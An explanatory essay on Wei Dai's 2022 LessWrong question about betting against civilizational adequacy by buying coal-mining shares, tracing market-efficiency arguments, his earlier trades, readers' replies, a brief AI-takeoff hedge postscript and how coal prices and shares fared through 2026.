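# Wei Dai's "How to bet against civilizational adequacy?" and the problem of betting on AI pessimism

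## Market efficiency, civilizational adequacy and Wei Dai's trades before 2022

On 12 August 2022, the programmer Wei Dai posted the question *How to bet against civilizational adequacy?* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He asked how an investor could make money if civilization handles its problems worse than financial markets expect, and his main example was the shares of coal-mining companies. His home page lists rationality and AI safety among his interests.

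The word "adequacy" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong. "Civilizational inadequacy" is the thesis that large institutions often fail at important tasks even when the remedy is known. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) asked when a person can reasonably expect to do better than experts and institutions. He thought this expectation was almost never reasonable for the share prices of large companies.

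### When a failure offers no profit

The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the claim that prices in major financial markets already reflect the available information. In an old joke about it, one economist sees a $20 bill on the pavement, and another replies that it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up. Yudkowsky adds that a bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down. He compares an apparent error in the short-term price of a large company's shares to the bill in Grand Central. Firms pay people with physics PhDs to hunt for such errors, and whoever finds a systematic error of 1% can earn a billion dollars while correcting it.

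He defines a market as efficient if you cannot predict its average price movement. Suppose you see a 30% chance that a stock rises by $10, a 20% chance that it falls by $15 and a 50% chance that it doesn't move. The expected gain of $3 cancels the expected loss of $3, so the price is efficient for you, even if it moves sharply next week. It may not be efficient for a company insider who has seen the accounts.

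Yudkowsky uses an imaginary town, Boomville, to distinguish efficiency from a weaker property, inexploitability. About 10,000 of Boomville's 100,000 houses are for sale. Some 20,000 buyers believe that prices can only go up, while 10,000 hedge fund managers expect the local shale-oil business to collapse and house prices to fall with it. If Boomville were a listed share, the managers could short it by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later for less. Their selling would also push the price down. But nobody can borrow and sell a family's house, so the optimists bid against one another until half of them give up, and the price stays too high. The market is inefficient because the coming decline is predictable. It is still inexploitable, because someone who foresees the decline can only sell a house they already own or choose not to buy one.

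By contrast, when a house is on sale for far less than its value, any buyer with cash can correct the error, and there are many such buyers. Where short selling is hard, overpriced assets should therefore be common and underpriced ones rare. Dai later argued that coal shares were too cheap, and anyone who makes that argument has to explain why other people with money have not already bought them.

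Fees, taxes and betting restrictions can also keep a price wrong. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, PredictIt, a betting market open to Americans, put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60%, while Betfair, a larger international market, put it at 80%. In theory, a bettor could pay 60 cents for a Clinton contract on PredictIt and 20 cents for a Trump contract on Betfair, then collect a dollar whichever candidate won, a return of 25%. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850, US rules restricted betting on overseas markets, and income tax would have taken over a third of any gain. Yudkowsky calculated that he could expect to make about $30 by buying Clinton contracts on PredictIt. He argued that it would be a mistake to blame the fees for keeping him from free money, because without them traders would already have closed the gap.

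Adequacy extends this reasoning to things that nobody trades. Yudkowsky calls a part of society adequate at some task if people have already taken the obvious cheap opportunities to do it. His test case is winter depression. The standard treatment is half an hour in front of a 10,000-lux lightbox, and about half of the patients tested respond. Suppose some of the others would recover if they strung about 130 bright LED bulbs around a two-bedroom apartment. This would cost about $1,000 a patient and could help 3% of Americans, or some nine million people. Someone with great faith in society would conclude that the bulbs can't work, since otherwise a company would be selling them.

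Yudkowsky answers with a toy model of research in which scientists chase citations and funders chase prestige. If the scientists alone had the wrong incentive, one altruistic scientist could take the best neglected project to a willing funder, and it would no longer be neglected. When both groups have other goals, an altruist in either group probably finds no partner in the other. A cheap remedy can then go unused for years, and a clever outsider has no market price to bet against.

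Even where a market price exists, someone who sees that an institution is failing sometimes can't profit from it. Yudkowsky, relying on economics bloggers he trusted, believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy did better. An outsider could not profit by shorting Japanese shares either, because other investors knew about the policy and share prices already allowed for it. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale, and real growth of 2.3% followed. One spell of growth is weak evidence about monetary policy, but the point about profit holds even if the bloggers were wrong about Japan. To profit from an institution's failure, an investor has to expect a worse failure than the price already allows for, and has to find something to buy or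 short whose price will move when other investors come to agree.

### The coronavirus puts

Until 2020 Dai believed in the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), or at least doubted that trying to beat the market was worth his time. He kept all his investments in index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index. But he had long been curious about exceptional opportunities, and in an earlier post, *Look for the Next Tech Gold Rush?*, he had asked readers which fields might produce one.

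In February 2020 Dai commented on the new coronavirus in LessWrong's monthly *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020). He wrote that governments would keep lagging behind the outbreak because officials feared the political and economic consequences of overreacting, and every recent alarm, from SARS to Ebola, had turned out to be false. Later he added a reason to think investors were too calm. Shares had not fallen much during the 1918 influenza pandemic, but wartime censors had played it down and people had kept working in the factories.

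He had already placed his bet on 10 February, when he cashed out about a tenth of his portfolio and bought put options on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A put option is a contract that gains value when the price of an asset falls, and it can expire worthless. Many investors buy puts as a hedge, a holding meant to pay off in a scenario that would otherwise hurt them, but Dai bought his because he thought the market was wrong. The contract he named would pay out at expiry only if the index was below 3,000 on 17 April. The index was well above that when he bought it.

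Shares kept rising for another week, and the puts lost about 40% of their value before the market fell sharply. When the puts had reached eight times what he paid, Dai reasoned that traders on 10 February must have put the chance of such a bad outcome below one in eight, because otherwise the puts would have cost more. He wrote that for him this was "a final nail in the coffin of EMH". At its peak the position was worth 30 to 50 times the stake. He sold some of it along the way and rolled much of the rest into options with later expiry dates, which became almost worthless. He ended with about ten times what he had put in.

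With a portfolio of $100,000, he would have put $10,000 into the puts, and they would have grown to $100,000. If the other $90,000 held its value, the total would be $190,000, so this one trade roughly doubled the whole portfolio. If the market had stayed up, the trade would have cost him a tenth of the portfolio.

Dai acknowledged that he had been lucky. He noted in the *Open & Welcome Thread* that the puts had been unusually cheap, apparently because traders had got used to central banks rescuing the market, and that he hadn't known this when he bought them. He also hadn't foreseen that Russia would refuse to join Saudi Arabia in cutting oil production, or that US health agencies would bungle their own test kits and hold up everyone else's. His father came from Wuhan and he had visited the city several times, so the outbreak may have felt real to him sooner than it did to most Americans.

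The testing failure complicates the case for trying to make a living by betting on institutional failure. Officials did worse than expected and Dai profited, but he hadn't predicted how they would fail. He then lost most of his paper gains because of an institutional success. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury moved to support the economy much faster than he expected, and he was still holding puts when prices recovered.

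### How much one trade can prove

The trade impressed people who took efficient markets seriously, including Yudkowsky, who said it had shaken his faith in them. A blogger at Econlib, an economics site, thought the foresight of Dai and others in the LessWrong circle should weaken belief in the efficient market hypothesis, "but only a little bit". He recalled that the crash of October 1987 had also seemed inconsistent with the hypothesis.

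Richard Meadows, a former market reporter, wrote the longest reply, posted on LessWrong in May 2020. He disputed that the market had been slow. On 20 February, about when US shares began to fall, Italy had only four known cases, and a sensible investor could still expect the virus to be contained as SARS had been. Prices may have been right given what people knew then, in which case the early sellers had won a gamble they could just as well have lost.

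One side of every trade ends up looking clever, even if it was only lucky. Meadows invented an Uncle George who buys Apple shares because he likes his new phone, then watches them beat the index. If a whole country tossed coins, about one person in 32,800 would call fifteen in a row correctly, and that person would be the one interviewed on television. Meadows accepted that some people beat the market. But most hedge funds underperform, even though some fly drones over Walmart's parking lots to count shopping carts. His version of the EMH is that nobody should expect to win without an edge of that kind, except by chance. He admitted that a theory which can explain away every counterexample is bad science, but defended it as a rule of thumb. He wanted anyone who claimed an edge to show either a great deal of money or a complete record of returns, compared with a benchmark of similar risk.

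Dai had conceded part of this in advance. He had called the trade a final nail only "at least for me", since strangers mostly hear about the winners and are right to discount such stories. But he had not picked himself out of a crowd of gamblers after the fact, so for him a tenfold return was still strong evidence. Another critic objected that a position which swings from 50 times the stake to 10 looks like gambling. Dai replied that he knew someone who had made the opposite mistake and sold their puts too early, which would make their record look smoother but had earned them less than they could have made. He thought both of them had beaten the market, though neither had worked out when to sell.

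His distinction between the private and the public view is sound, but even on the private view, one trade is limited evidence. Suppose a fairly priced bet pays tenfold about one time in ten. Someone who initially gives Dai a 1% chance of having a real edge, and generously assumes that an edge would make the win certain, should raise that chance to about 9% after the win (the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99). That is a big change, but luck is still a much more likely explanation. Someone who knew about Dai's earlier gains in cryptocurrency might start with a higher estimate. To make a much stronger case for an edge, though, he needed more wins, preferably of a different kind.

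### The search for more mispricings

In *Tips/tricks/notes on optimizing investments*, Dai (2020) wrote that he rather missed believing in the efficient market hypothesis, because without it he worried about every good investment he might be failing to make. He suggested looking for mispriced assets in sectors where owners had to sell regardless of value, among other places. For example, many shares in oil and gas pipeline companies belonged to funds that had borrowed money to buy them and had to keep their debt under a fixed ratio. When prices fell in March 2020, the funds had to sell shares to stay under that ratio, which drove prices down further and forced more sales. Forced selling of this kind can make an asset too cheap even though any buyer with cash could correct the price.

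By December 2020, Dai had a list of what he called anti-EMH evidence. The most profitable items on it were three blank-check companies (SPACs). A SPAC sells shares, puts the proceeds in a trust that holds short-term government debt or something similar, and looks for a private firm to merge with. Before the merger goes through, shareholders can redeem their shares for a portion of the trust, usually about $10 a share. Someone who buys at the redemption value and waits should at worst get their money back, and gains if other investors like the merger enough to bid up the price. Under the EMH, a share with that floor and a real chance of rising ought to cost more than the floor. Dai bought shares in the three SPACs at slightly above the floor, and brought his net cost below it by selling other traders the right to buy the shares from him at a set price. The three shares rose by between 70%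 and 200% in two months.

A reader pointed out that blank-check companies as a group had done worse than the S&P 500, and that waiting ties up money that could be in an index fund. Dai replied that his money was in the market too, because he had borrowed cheaply to buy these shares on top of his other investments. That answers the point about waiting, but it doesn't show that he could pick the right three again. By then, the shares he still held in the three made up nearly half of his portfolio.

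Another item can be checked with arithmetic alone. Ashford Hospitality Trust, a hotel owner, offered to swap each of its preferred shares for 5.58 common shares, and the offer closed on 20 November 2020. Shortly before the deadline, a common share cost up to half as much as a preferred share, so a trader who bought $100 of preferred shares could expect to receive common shares with a market price of up to $279. The company could have cancelled the offer, but it went ahead on the stated terms. The common shares could also have fallen before the new ones arrived, and a trader could guard against that only by shorting them, which brings back the problem of Boomville.

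Dai also described two securities that were supposed to pay the same dividends and had long traded at nearly the same price, until one sometimes cost over 10% more than the other. A commenter suggested that professionals normally keep the prices of such pairs close together, but that each firm limits how much it will risk, and in volatile markets they run out of money to bet with. An amateur with spare cash can then make the trade.

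Dai also drew a narrower conclusion. He now thought the useful question was how much skill and how much money under management an investor needs before active investing beats index funds, and the cases on his list had persuaded him that the bar was lower than he had believed. A large sum can even be a handicap. Dai had guessed that hedge funds ignored some mispriced options because the markets for them were too small to be worth the trouble. His view is close to Meadows's, since both men accepted that some people can beat the market, but they differed over how hard it is. Dai's list could not settle that disagreement, because it contained only the mispricings that one investor happened to notice in a very strange year, not the complete record that Meadows had asked for.

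## The August 2022 post and its replies

By August 2022 Dai had moved on from hotel shares and blank-check companies to coal. Coal cost two to four times as much as normal, depending on the kind, yet shares in coal-mining companies were cheap. In a post barely a page long, he argued that buying those shares was a bet against civilizational adequacy and asked readers for similar bets.

Power stations burn thermal coal, and steelmakers use metallurgical coal. According to the International Energy Agency's *Coal Market Update* (2022), high-grade thermal coal at the Australian port of Newcastle reached $425 a tonne in May 2022, nine times its price in September 2020. Demand had recovered from the pandemic faster than mines could raise output. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned Russian coal, and floods disrupted mining in Australia. The price of metallurgical coal was less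 extreme, at about double its long-term average on 1 July, according to the Queensland Government's *Coal industry prospers under bipartisan progressive coal royalties* (2022).

### What the share prices implied

Dai compared each miner's enterprise value with its "spot" free cash flow. Enterprise value is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. Free cash flow is what the company has left after running costs, taxes and investment, and the "spot" version assumes that the coal price stays the same. Miners were trading at one to two times their annual spot free cash flow, so if coal prices held, they could earn back their enterprise value in under two years.

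A hypothetical mining company has free cash flow of $100 million a year and an enterprise value of $150 million. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, $100 million received in one year is worth $90.9 million today, and $100 million received in two years is worth $82.6 million. The first year's cash covers $90.9 million of the price, and about 72% of the second year's covers the rest. The price is fair if the company earns at its present rate for about 1.7 years and nothing after that.

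A less gloomy forecast fits the same price. Suppose the cash drops to $11 million a year after the first year and stays there for nine more years. An ordinary fall in the coal price could cause this drop, because a miner's costs don't fall with the price. If the invented miner sells coal at $400 a tonne and spends $100 a tonne to produce it, it clears $300. If coal then returns to its normal price of $134, about a third as much, the miner clears $34 a tonne, or 11% of what it cleared before (ignoring tax).

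That was roughly what Dai thought the market expected, and some forecasters expected it too. Queensland Treasury's *Budget Strategy and Outlook 2022–23* (2022) assumed that coal prices would return to normal in 2023. AME (2022), a commodity research firm, predicted that thermal coal prices would fall more slowly, to $270 a tonne in 2023 and $200 in 2024.

A reader called Gurkenglas checked the claim against futures, which are contracts for later delivery, and found a table in which coal for later delivery cost more than coal for immediate delivery. Dai answered that the table was for an Appalachian coal contract that had stopped trading in 2021. Dai was right about the direction of prices, since the IEA reported that European coal for later delivery was much cheaper than coal for immediate delivery. But it wasn't cheap by past standards. The price for 2024 delivery had doubled between March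 and June, and in July it was $230 a tonne.

At $230 the invented miner would clear $130 a tonne. If it did so from the second year to the fourth, the cash from its first four years would have a present value of about $189 million, well above its $150 million price. So the shares could look cheap even to someone who expected coal prices to fall sharply. Some stock analysts were much gloomier than the futures traders. Guy Le Page noted in his stockbroking column *Guy on Rocks* in late August that the bank Macquarie had valued the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal on the assumption of $80 coal from the 2026 financial year, when futures for the same period were above $250. Le Page openly favoured coal shares, but the gap between those two prices supports Dai's case better than anything in the post itself.

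Gurkenglas also asked for a source for the claim that miners could pay for themselves so quickly. Dai said it was hard to find one, because professional analysts never assumed that coal prices would stay the same, and many miners were still delivering coal under contracts they had signed when it was cheaper. He offered Whitehaven as an exception, saying it had generated about 25% of its enterprise value in cash in one quarter.

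Published figures support this. Whitehaven Coal's *June 2022 Quarter Production Report* (2022) gave A$1.4 billion of cash generated in three months and A$1.0 billion of net cash. According to Teboneras (2022), in *Why did the Whitehaven Coal share price just hit an 11-year high?*, the company's shares were worth about A$6.15 billion the day before the post. Subtracting the net cash leaves an enterprise value of A$5.15 billion, and A$1.4 billion is 27% of that. Macquarie's estimate, which Le Page also quoted, was more modest. It put a year's free cash flow at current prices at over 45% of the share price, which implies a payback period of up to 2.2 years. The shares had risen in the meantime, and the cash from one record quarter may not have allowed for tax due later.

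Whitehaven was also an unusually good example. Dai told Gurkenglas to confirm on a price chart that coal still cost about what it had in the previous quarter. That was true of high-grade thermal coal, which made up over three quarters of Whitehaven's sales. Argus' *Europe seeks Australian met not thermal coal* (2022) put its price at a record $434.84 a tonne on 19 August. But Argus had semi-soft coking coal, a metallurgical grade, at $175.50 on 2 August, down from $422.20 in late May. Two of the miners Dai owned, Arch and Alpha, depended heavily on metallurgical coal, so the cash they made in the last quarter was a poor guide to what they would make in the next.

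### Who refused to buy

Dai gave a second reason for the low share prices. Many funds have environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, and a fund that bought coal shares risked having clients move their money to a rival. A manager might therefore not buy the shares even if they seemed a bargain.

But ESG rules bind only some investors. Anyone else with cash could have bought coal shares until they stopped being cheap, and many people had already bought some. In May 2022 S&P Global (2022), a financial data company, listed BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and the hedge fund manager Elliott among the investors in US coal companies. Shares in Peabody, the largest US coal producer, had risen from 83 cents in November 2020 to $21.42. If the shares were still cheap relative to profits, it was because profits had also risen sharply.

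In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimated how much ethical selling should matter. When some investors refuse to hold a share, its price has to fall until others will buy it, and those buyers then earn a higher return. They put this extra return at only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points) a year, because socially conscious investors held less than 2% of US stock market wealth and everyone else was willing to swap one large basket of shares for another. Ethical investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. The estimate is for a shunned group containing about a quarter of all companies, and coal is a much smaller and less typical group, so the exact figure may not carry over. Even so, it is hard to explain a company trading at 1.5 times its annual cash flow with an effect of this size.

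Green and Vallee (2023), in *Can Finance Save the World?*, studied banks that had promised to stop financing coal. Coal firms that had long relied on these banks cut their annual debt issuance by 24%, and there was little sign that they found other lenders or sold new shares instead. A new lender has to learn about a borrower from scratch, so replacing a loan takes much longer than selling a share.

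This result does little to show that coal shares were too cheap, but it suggests that ESG could help the bet in another way. Miners who can't borrow open fewer mines, so coal stays scarce and the owners of existing mines profit. Even if the shares stayed unpopular forever, a buyer could still do well from dividends. Arch had announced that it would pay out half of its spare cash each quarter and use the rest mainly to buy back securities or pay special dividends.

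### Three ways for civilization to disappoint

As Dai saw it, a buyer of coal shares was betting on three things. In the short run, the war in Ukraine would continue, along with the sanctions and the disruption to trade. Energy producers outside Russia would not respond much to high prices. In the longer run, humanity would find it harder than the market thought to stop burning coal for energy or using it to make steel and cement. (Two years later gwern, another LessWrong user, would ask him how many of the three had happened.)

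A reader named Trinley Goldenberg asked whether picking stocks was already a bet against civilizational adequacy. Dai replied that even an adequate civilization needs stock pickers, because somebody has to set the prices if everyone else buys index funds. But Dai said people in such a civilization probably wouldn't settle their conflicts by bombing, starving or freezing each other, "or shut down nuclear power plants in the middle of an energy crisis".

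Goldenberg was talking about large investment firms, while Dai was talking about governments and energy systems. Investment firms employ professionals who study companies full time, and anyone who picks stocks is betting against all this money and expertise. Dai's trade needed both kinds of institution to fail. If governments bungled the energy crisis but investors expected this, the price of coal shares would already allow for it, just as Japanese share prices had allowed for the Bank of Japan's mistakes.

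According to the IEA, traders thought the coal shortage would be brief when prices first peaked in October 2021, but by July 2022 they expected it to last. Someone who bought coal shares in August because the war looked likely to drag on was therefore acting on an idea that the market had already largely priced in. To profit, they needed the shortage to be worse than $230 coal in 2024 implied, or stock market investors to be too pessimistic about the profits that $230 coal would bring. The second is an ordinary argument about valuation, and it could be correct even in a well-run civilization.

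The price of coal is also a noisy measure of how well civilization is doing. Queensland Treasury blamed the high prices partly on heavy rain in Mongolia, China and Australia, on COVID-19 and on a mine accident. It expected prices to fall partly because China's economy was slowing and the country was relying more on its own coal. Dai's three propositions cover none of these factors, so all three could come true while coal became cheaper. The evidence for the second proposition was also mixed. China had raised production in late 2021, and prices eased. S&P Global reported that US production rose by only about 8% that year, from 535 million to 578 million tons, because mining companies hesitated to spend heavily on new mines when power stations were closing.

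In reply to Goldenberg's second point, Dai conceded that it "actually is pretty hard to beat the professionals by stockpicking", and that he had found fewer opportunities than he once expected. He thought his successful stock picks had come from two situations. Sometimes a flood of inexperienced money, such as government stimulus checks, had overwhelmed the professionals and left many assets mispriced. At other times ESG concerns had kept the professionals away. He didn't know how to account for his coronavirus puts, which he regarded more as a bet on the whole economy. The first situation had largely passed by 2022, so he had concentrated his portfolio in what he called anti-ESG bets, and this was why he was asking for other ideas. He listed seven holdings: the coal miners Peabody, Arch, Alpha, Stanmore and Yancoal, and the oil companies Petrobras and VAALCO. If ESG concerns were not the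 main reason for these stocks' low prices, he was making a concentrated bet on fossil fuel prices with less reason to expect to win it.

### Whether the winner gets paid

A reader called Dagon pointed out that a passive investor, who has no say in running the business, is betting *for* civilizational adequacy. The investor needs courts, exchanges and governments to keep honouring ownership. A partial collapse, or even a corrupt or stupid rule change, is enough to stop the payments. Dai accepted this: "Apparently I'm still a believer in civilizational adequacy, at least to this extent!" He didn't see a way round it, since if he ran a mine himself, a government could still tax or seize it, and he would have more of his money in one place.

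The objection implies that people can bet on only some kinds of failure. Coal shares pay off when governments are bad at ending wars and building power stations, but only if those governments are still good at enforcing property rights.

Dagon also named some dangers particular to coal. The companies might have so much debt that a small fall in prices would bankrupt them, governments might regulate them out of business or take their profits, and private owners might hold the rights to most of the coal in the ground. Dai replied that only the danger from governments was a real issue. He had good evidence on debt, at least, since Whitehaven had more cash than debt and S&P Global described American miners' finances as fairly clean after a wave of bankruptcies.

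The danger from governments had already become real in Queensland, which raised the royalties that coal companies pay the state from 1 July 2022. Until then the top rate had been 15%, on the part of the price above A$150 a tonne. According to Queensland Treasury, the new rates were 20% on the part between A$175 and A$225, 30% on the part between A$225 and A$300, and 40% above that. For coal selling at A$500 a tonne, this raises the royalty from about A$66 a tonne to about A$130. The rate is highest when coal is most expensive, which is when the bet is supposed to pay off. Stanmore, one of Dai's holdings, mined only in Queensland.

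The Queensland Government argued that the royalties had not harmed investors because Stanmore's shares had risen 91% in six months, but those six months came before the new rates took effect. The state also noted that Indonesia had raised its coal royalties to as much as 28%. An investor who expects governments to mishandle an energy crisis should probably also expect them to raise taxes on companies that profit from it.

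Dagon thought markets are right on average but can be far off about a single company, and couldn't see how to find the truth about coal without a lot of work and some insider knowledge. Dai agreed that it took a lot of work. He got his "insider knowledge" from a former coal industry analyst who shared opinions on Twitter, and hoped he wasn't just fooling himself or getting lucky. This is a small advantage by the standard Meadows had set in 2020, because anyone else on Twitter could read the same analyst.

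### Other bets that readers proposed

Elizabeth, another reader, warned that nobody could buy the whole coal industry at once because the only coal exchange-traded fund had closed. VanEck (2020), which ran the fund, had decided to liquidate it in December 2020 after reviewing its performance, size and investor interest. Peabody's shares had been at 83 cents three weeks earlier, so the fund closed just before the kind of recovery its owners would have been waiting for.

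Without a fund, a buyer had to choose companies and learn the details that Dai listed at the end of his post, such as grades of coal, blending, trade routes and contracts. Overlooking the grades alone could lead to a bad choice. On 19 August, Argus priced coal with 6,000 kilocalories per kilogram at $434.84 a tonne and coal with 5,500 at $199.28. The lower grade had 8% less energy but cost less than half as much. Whitehaven was mixing some lower-grade coal into its best coal and selling the blend at a price based on the higher grade.

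A reader called ike suggested IPv4 addresses, the numbers that identify devices under the internet's older addressing system. Only about four billion exist, and people still pay for them even though engineers have spent decades trying to move everyone to a newer system with vastly more. This resembles Dai's third proposition, because the owner gains if a planned transition takes longer than buyers expect. But the delay is well known, so the price of an address presumably already reflects the expectation of a long transition.

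Martin Vlach proposed privacy cryptocurrencies such as Zcash and Monero, which can hide who is paying whom, as a bet that governments will fail to fit cryptocurrency into financial regulation. Vlach warned that the risks were high. An owner would need governments to be too clumsy either to regulate the coins well or to ban exchanges from trading them.

A reader named Ben argued that if many investors refuse to own weapons makers, coal mines and casinos, those companies must offer a better mix of risk and return to attract other investors. Ben added that someone who cares more about children's lives than about rainforest could invest in an Amazon logging company and give the profits to charity. On this reasoning, the extra return compensates investors for owning something that others find distasteful. It doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake, so it would exist even in an efficient market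 and an adequate civilization. If ESG explained why Dai's coal shares were cheap, part of the return on what he called a bet against adequacy was this kind of compensation.

### The postscript on AI

In a postscript, Dai suggested that coal could also be a hedge against a soft AI takeoff, in which AI rapidly transforms the economy over years. He thought "all bets are off" in a hard takeoff, which would happen too fast for people or markets to respond.

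He asked readers to imagine that AI was making the world economy double every few years. Doubling every three years means growth of about 26% a year. Factories, buildings and machines would need far more electricity and steel, and most steelmaking uses coal. New mines take years to open, so if demand jumped and supply couldn't keep up, the price of coal would rise and the owners of working mines would benefit.

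The weak point is the supply of alternatives to coal. An economy that can double in three years could presumably also build solar farms, gas plants and reactors much faster than today's can, so coal would be scarce only until they were running. Dagon's objection also applies, since a government facing an economic upheaval might not let shareholders keep the windfall.

This idea is separate from the main bet because Dai wasn't predicting that civilization would mishandle AI, and an economy that doubles every few years is hardly a failure. A hedge also doesn't have to beat the market, so someone who expects to lose their job in a soft takeoff might sensibly hold coal shares at a fair price. In August 2022 the hedge may have looked especially cheap. The invented miner is priced at less than two years of the cash it generates at the current rate, so its owner pays almost nothing for exposure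 to a boom ten years away. But if coal returned to its normal price first, the owner could hold the shares at a loss for a long time before any boom. Dai also asked for other "unconventional" AI hedges, but none of the replies proposed one.

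## How the coal bet turned out, 2022 to 2026

A little over two years after the post, gwern quoted Dai's three propositions and asked how many had come true. Dai replied that the first obviously had. The war in Ukraine continued, and explosions had wrecked Nord Stream 1, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, within weeks of the post. He thought the other two were probably true, but he had found few energy statistics from after 2022 and couldn't back this up without a lot of research.

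The shares had still disappointed him. He named Peabody, Alpha, Arch and CONSOL Energy as the main US companies that mine only coal, and said they had been roughly flat as a group since August 2022, while the S&P 500 had risen by about a third. Dai blamed two things his propositions did not mention. Two mild winters had reduced energy demand, and thermal coal prices had crashed. Then China's property slump had lowered the price of metallurgical coal. He concluded that long-term investing was harder than he had thought.

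A correct forecast can still lead to a poor trade. Dai was right about the war, but the return on a coal share depends on the company's profits, which are also affected by the weather and Chinese construction, and on what other investors expected when the owner bought it.

Dai didn't say whether "flat" included dividends, which matter a great deal for a company priced at less than two years of its cash flow. Suppose the invented miner, bought for $150 million, pays out $100 million after a year and can then expect $11 million a year for nine more years. At a 10% discount rate, those later payments are worth about $63 million. The company's price would fall by more than half, but its owner would have gained about 9%, including the payout.

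Real miners were less extreme. In June 2022 Arch's dividend yield was 5.06%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Jefferies Loves About These 4 Coal Mining Stocks Now* (2022). Two years at that rate would return about 10% if the share price stayed flat. Arch had promised to pay out half of its spare cash, so shareholders may have received more while coal was expensive. Dividends narrowed the gap with the index, though probably not enough to make the four companies a good bet.

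The four-company basket also differed from Dai's own portfolio. It included CONSOL, which was not among the seven holdings he listed in 2022, and left out his two Australian miners and two oil producers. Another reader, bhauth, checked five large companies that mine a lot of coal and thought only Coal India had done well. Most of the others, such as BHP and Rio Tinto, earn much of their money from other minerals.

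### The three propositions against later figures

The war and the sanctions lasted, as Dai expected, but Russian coal still reached buyers. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025) describes how exporters sent coal from Russia's eastern ports to other Asian markets when traditional customers such as Japan turned away. The exporters had to sell at a discount, but redirecting coal affects world prices much less than keeping it off the market.

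Dai's second proposition, that energy producers outside Russia would not respond much to high prices, looks wrong. China mines more than half of the world's coal, and the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) reports that China's annual output has risen by over a billion tonnes since 2020. By comparison, world coal imports in 2025 totalled 1.48 billion tonnes, according to the IEA. Part of China's increase came before Dai's post, but since 2022 the country has mined more coal than it needed, and its growing stockpiles have pushed prices down. Gas producers responded too. New suppliers began shipping liquefied natural gas (LNG), and Europe bought more of it from the United States.

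BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported in February that Europe had feared blackouts during cold spells, but mild temperatures had kept demand low and US coal and gas prices had slumped. Decena and Khan (2023) reported in *Lower earnings expected for most coal miners in Q2 2023* that coal was piling up by July and that analysts expected seven of eight US coal companies to earn less than in the previous quarter. But the IEA attributes the fall in thermal coal prices in 2023 to growing supply, cheaper gas, less worry about energy security and the new trade routes. So the supply response that Dai had bet against contributed to the losses, along with bad luck.

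The third proposition has held up better. World coal demand rose by 1.5% in 2024 and by 0.3% in 2025, to a record 8.84 billion tonnes. In December 2025 the IEA forecast a small decline for 2026, but it now expects demand to reach 8.94 billion tonnes. There are signs of a transition, since coal-fired power generation fell in both China and India in 2025, helped by new renewable plants in China and an early, strong monsoon in India, but the world is not yet burning much less coal.

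Record world demand for coal did little for American miners, because the growth was mostly in Asia. US power stations burned about 475 million short tons in 2022 and 414 million in 2023, a drop of 13%, according to S&P Global (2024). An investor who was right about humanity's dependence on coal could still have owned mines in a country that was using less of it.

### Where prices went

Newcastle thermal coal cost over $400 a tonne in 2022, traded at around $130 to $145 for much of 2024 and fell towards $100 in early 2025, according to the IEA. At $134 a tonne, the invented miner makes about 11% of the cash it made at the peak. The low share prices of August 2022 were consistent with almost exactly this outcome.

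Futures traders had greatly overestimated the price of coal. In July 2022 they were paying $230 for European coal to be delivered in 2024, but by June 2024 European futures were only a little above $120. AME's forecast of $200 for 2024 was also too high.

The best evidence for Dai's bet had been the gap between Macquarie's assumption of $80 coal from the 2026 financial year (July 2025 to June 2026) and futures prices above $250. Newcastle coal cost about $107 in December 2025 and averaged $139 in June 2026, even with a new war pushing the price up. Macquarie's assumption was too low, but the futures price was much further off. An investor who trusted futures over the analysts would have paid too much. This doesn't prove that futures were mispriced in 2022, since a fair price then had to allow for the chance of a long shortage.

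Metallurgical coal prices held up for longer. The best Australian grade averaged $235 a tonne in 2024 and fell to a low of $169 in March 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *Australia expects met coal exports to rise in 2025 despite trade uncertainty* (2025). Storms and transport problems in Queensland were restricting exports at the time, which would normally raise the price, but demand from Asian steelmakers was weak. The weak demand fits Dai's account of a slump in Chinese construction, and it hurt Arch and Alpha most.

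### A second energy crisis

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, gave coal owners another chance to profit. The Strait of Hormuz carries a great deal of LNG but almost no coal. When the LNG shipments collapsed, gas became expensive, and power companies in Asia and Europe burned more coal instead. By the end of March, coal prices were heading for a monthly gain of over 20%, their largest since May 2022, according to Trading Economics' *Coal Prices Slide as Energy Demand Softens* (2026).

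The rise was much smaller than in 2022 because, according to the IEA, coal and gas trade was disrupted less, prices started lower, and Europe had found more sources of gas since then. Futures for European coal rose only modestly, which suggests traders did not expect the shortage to last. Some of the adaptation that Dai had doubted was now protecting energy buyers from the effects of a new war.

Coal shares did not reliably follow the price of coal. By about late June, Peabody's shares were down 16.5% for the year, according to Equibles, even though Newcastle coal cost nearly 30% more than in December. Shares in Core Natural Resources, which Arch and CONSOL formed by merging in January 2025, were up 0.5%. Someone who bought Arch in 2022 and kept the shares ended up owning part of a company that also had CONSOL's thermal coal mines.

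Peabody's share price shows how much the result depended on timing:

| Date | Peabody share price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | about $28.80 | 24/7 Wall St. |
| 18 September 2024 | $22.63 | Macrotrends |
| 18 July 2025 | $15.60 | MarketBeat |
| Year to about 1 September 2026 | between $16.46 and $41.14 | Coinbase |

The later prices come from Macrotrends' *Peabody Energy* (2024), MarketBeat's *Peabody Energy (BTU) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2025) and a share page at Coinbase. The June 2022 price is from two months before the post, and the shares had been at $21.42 a few weeks earlier, so the result depends heavily on which starting price is used. An owner who sold near $41 did well, but one who sold in July 2025 had probably lost money, even after dividends.

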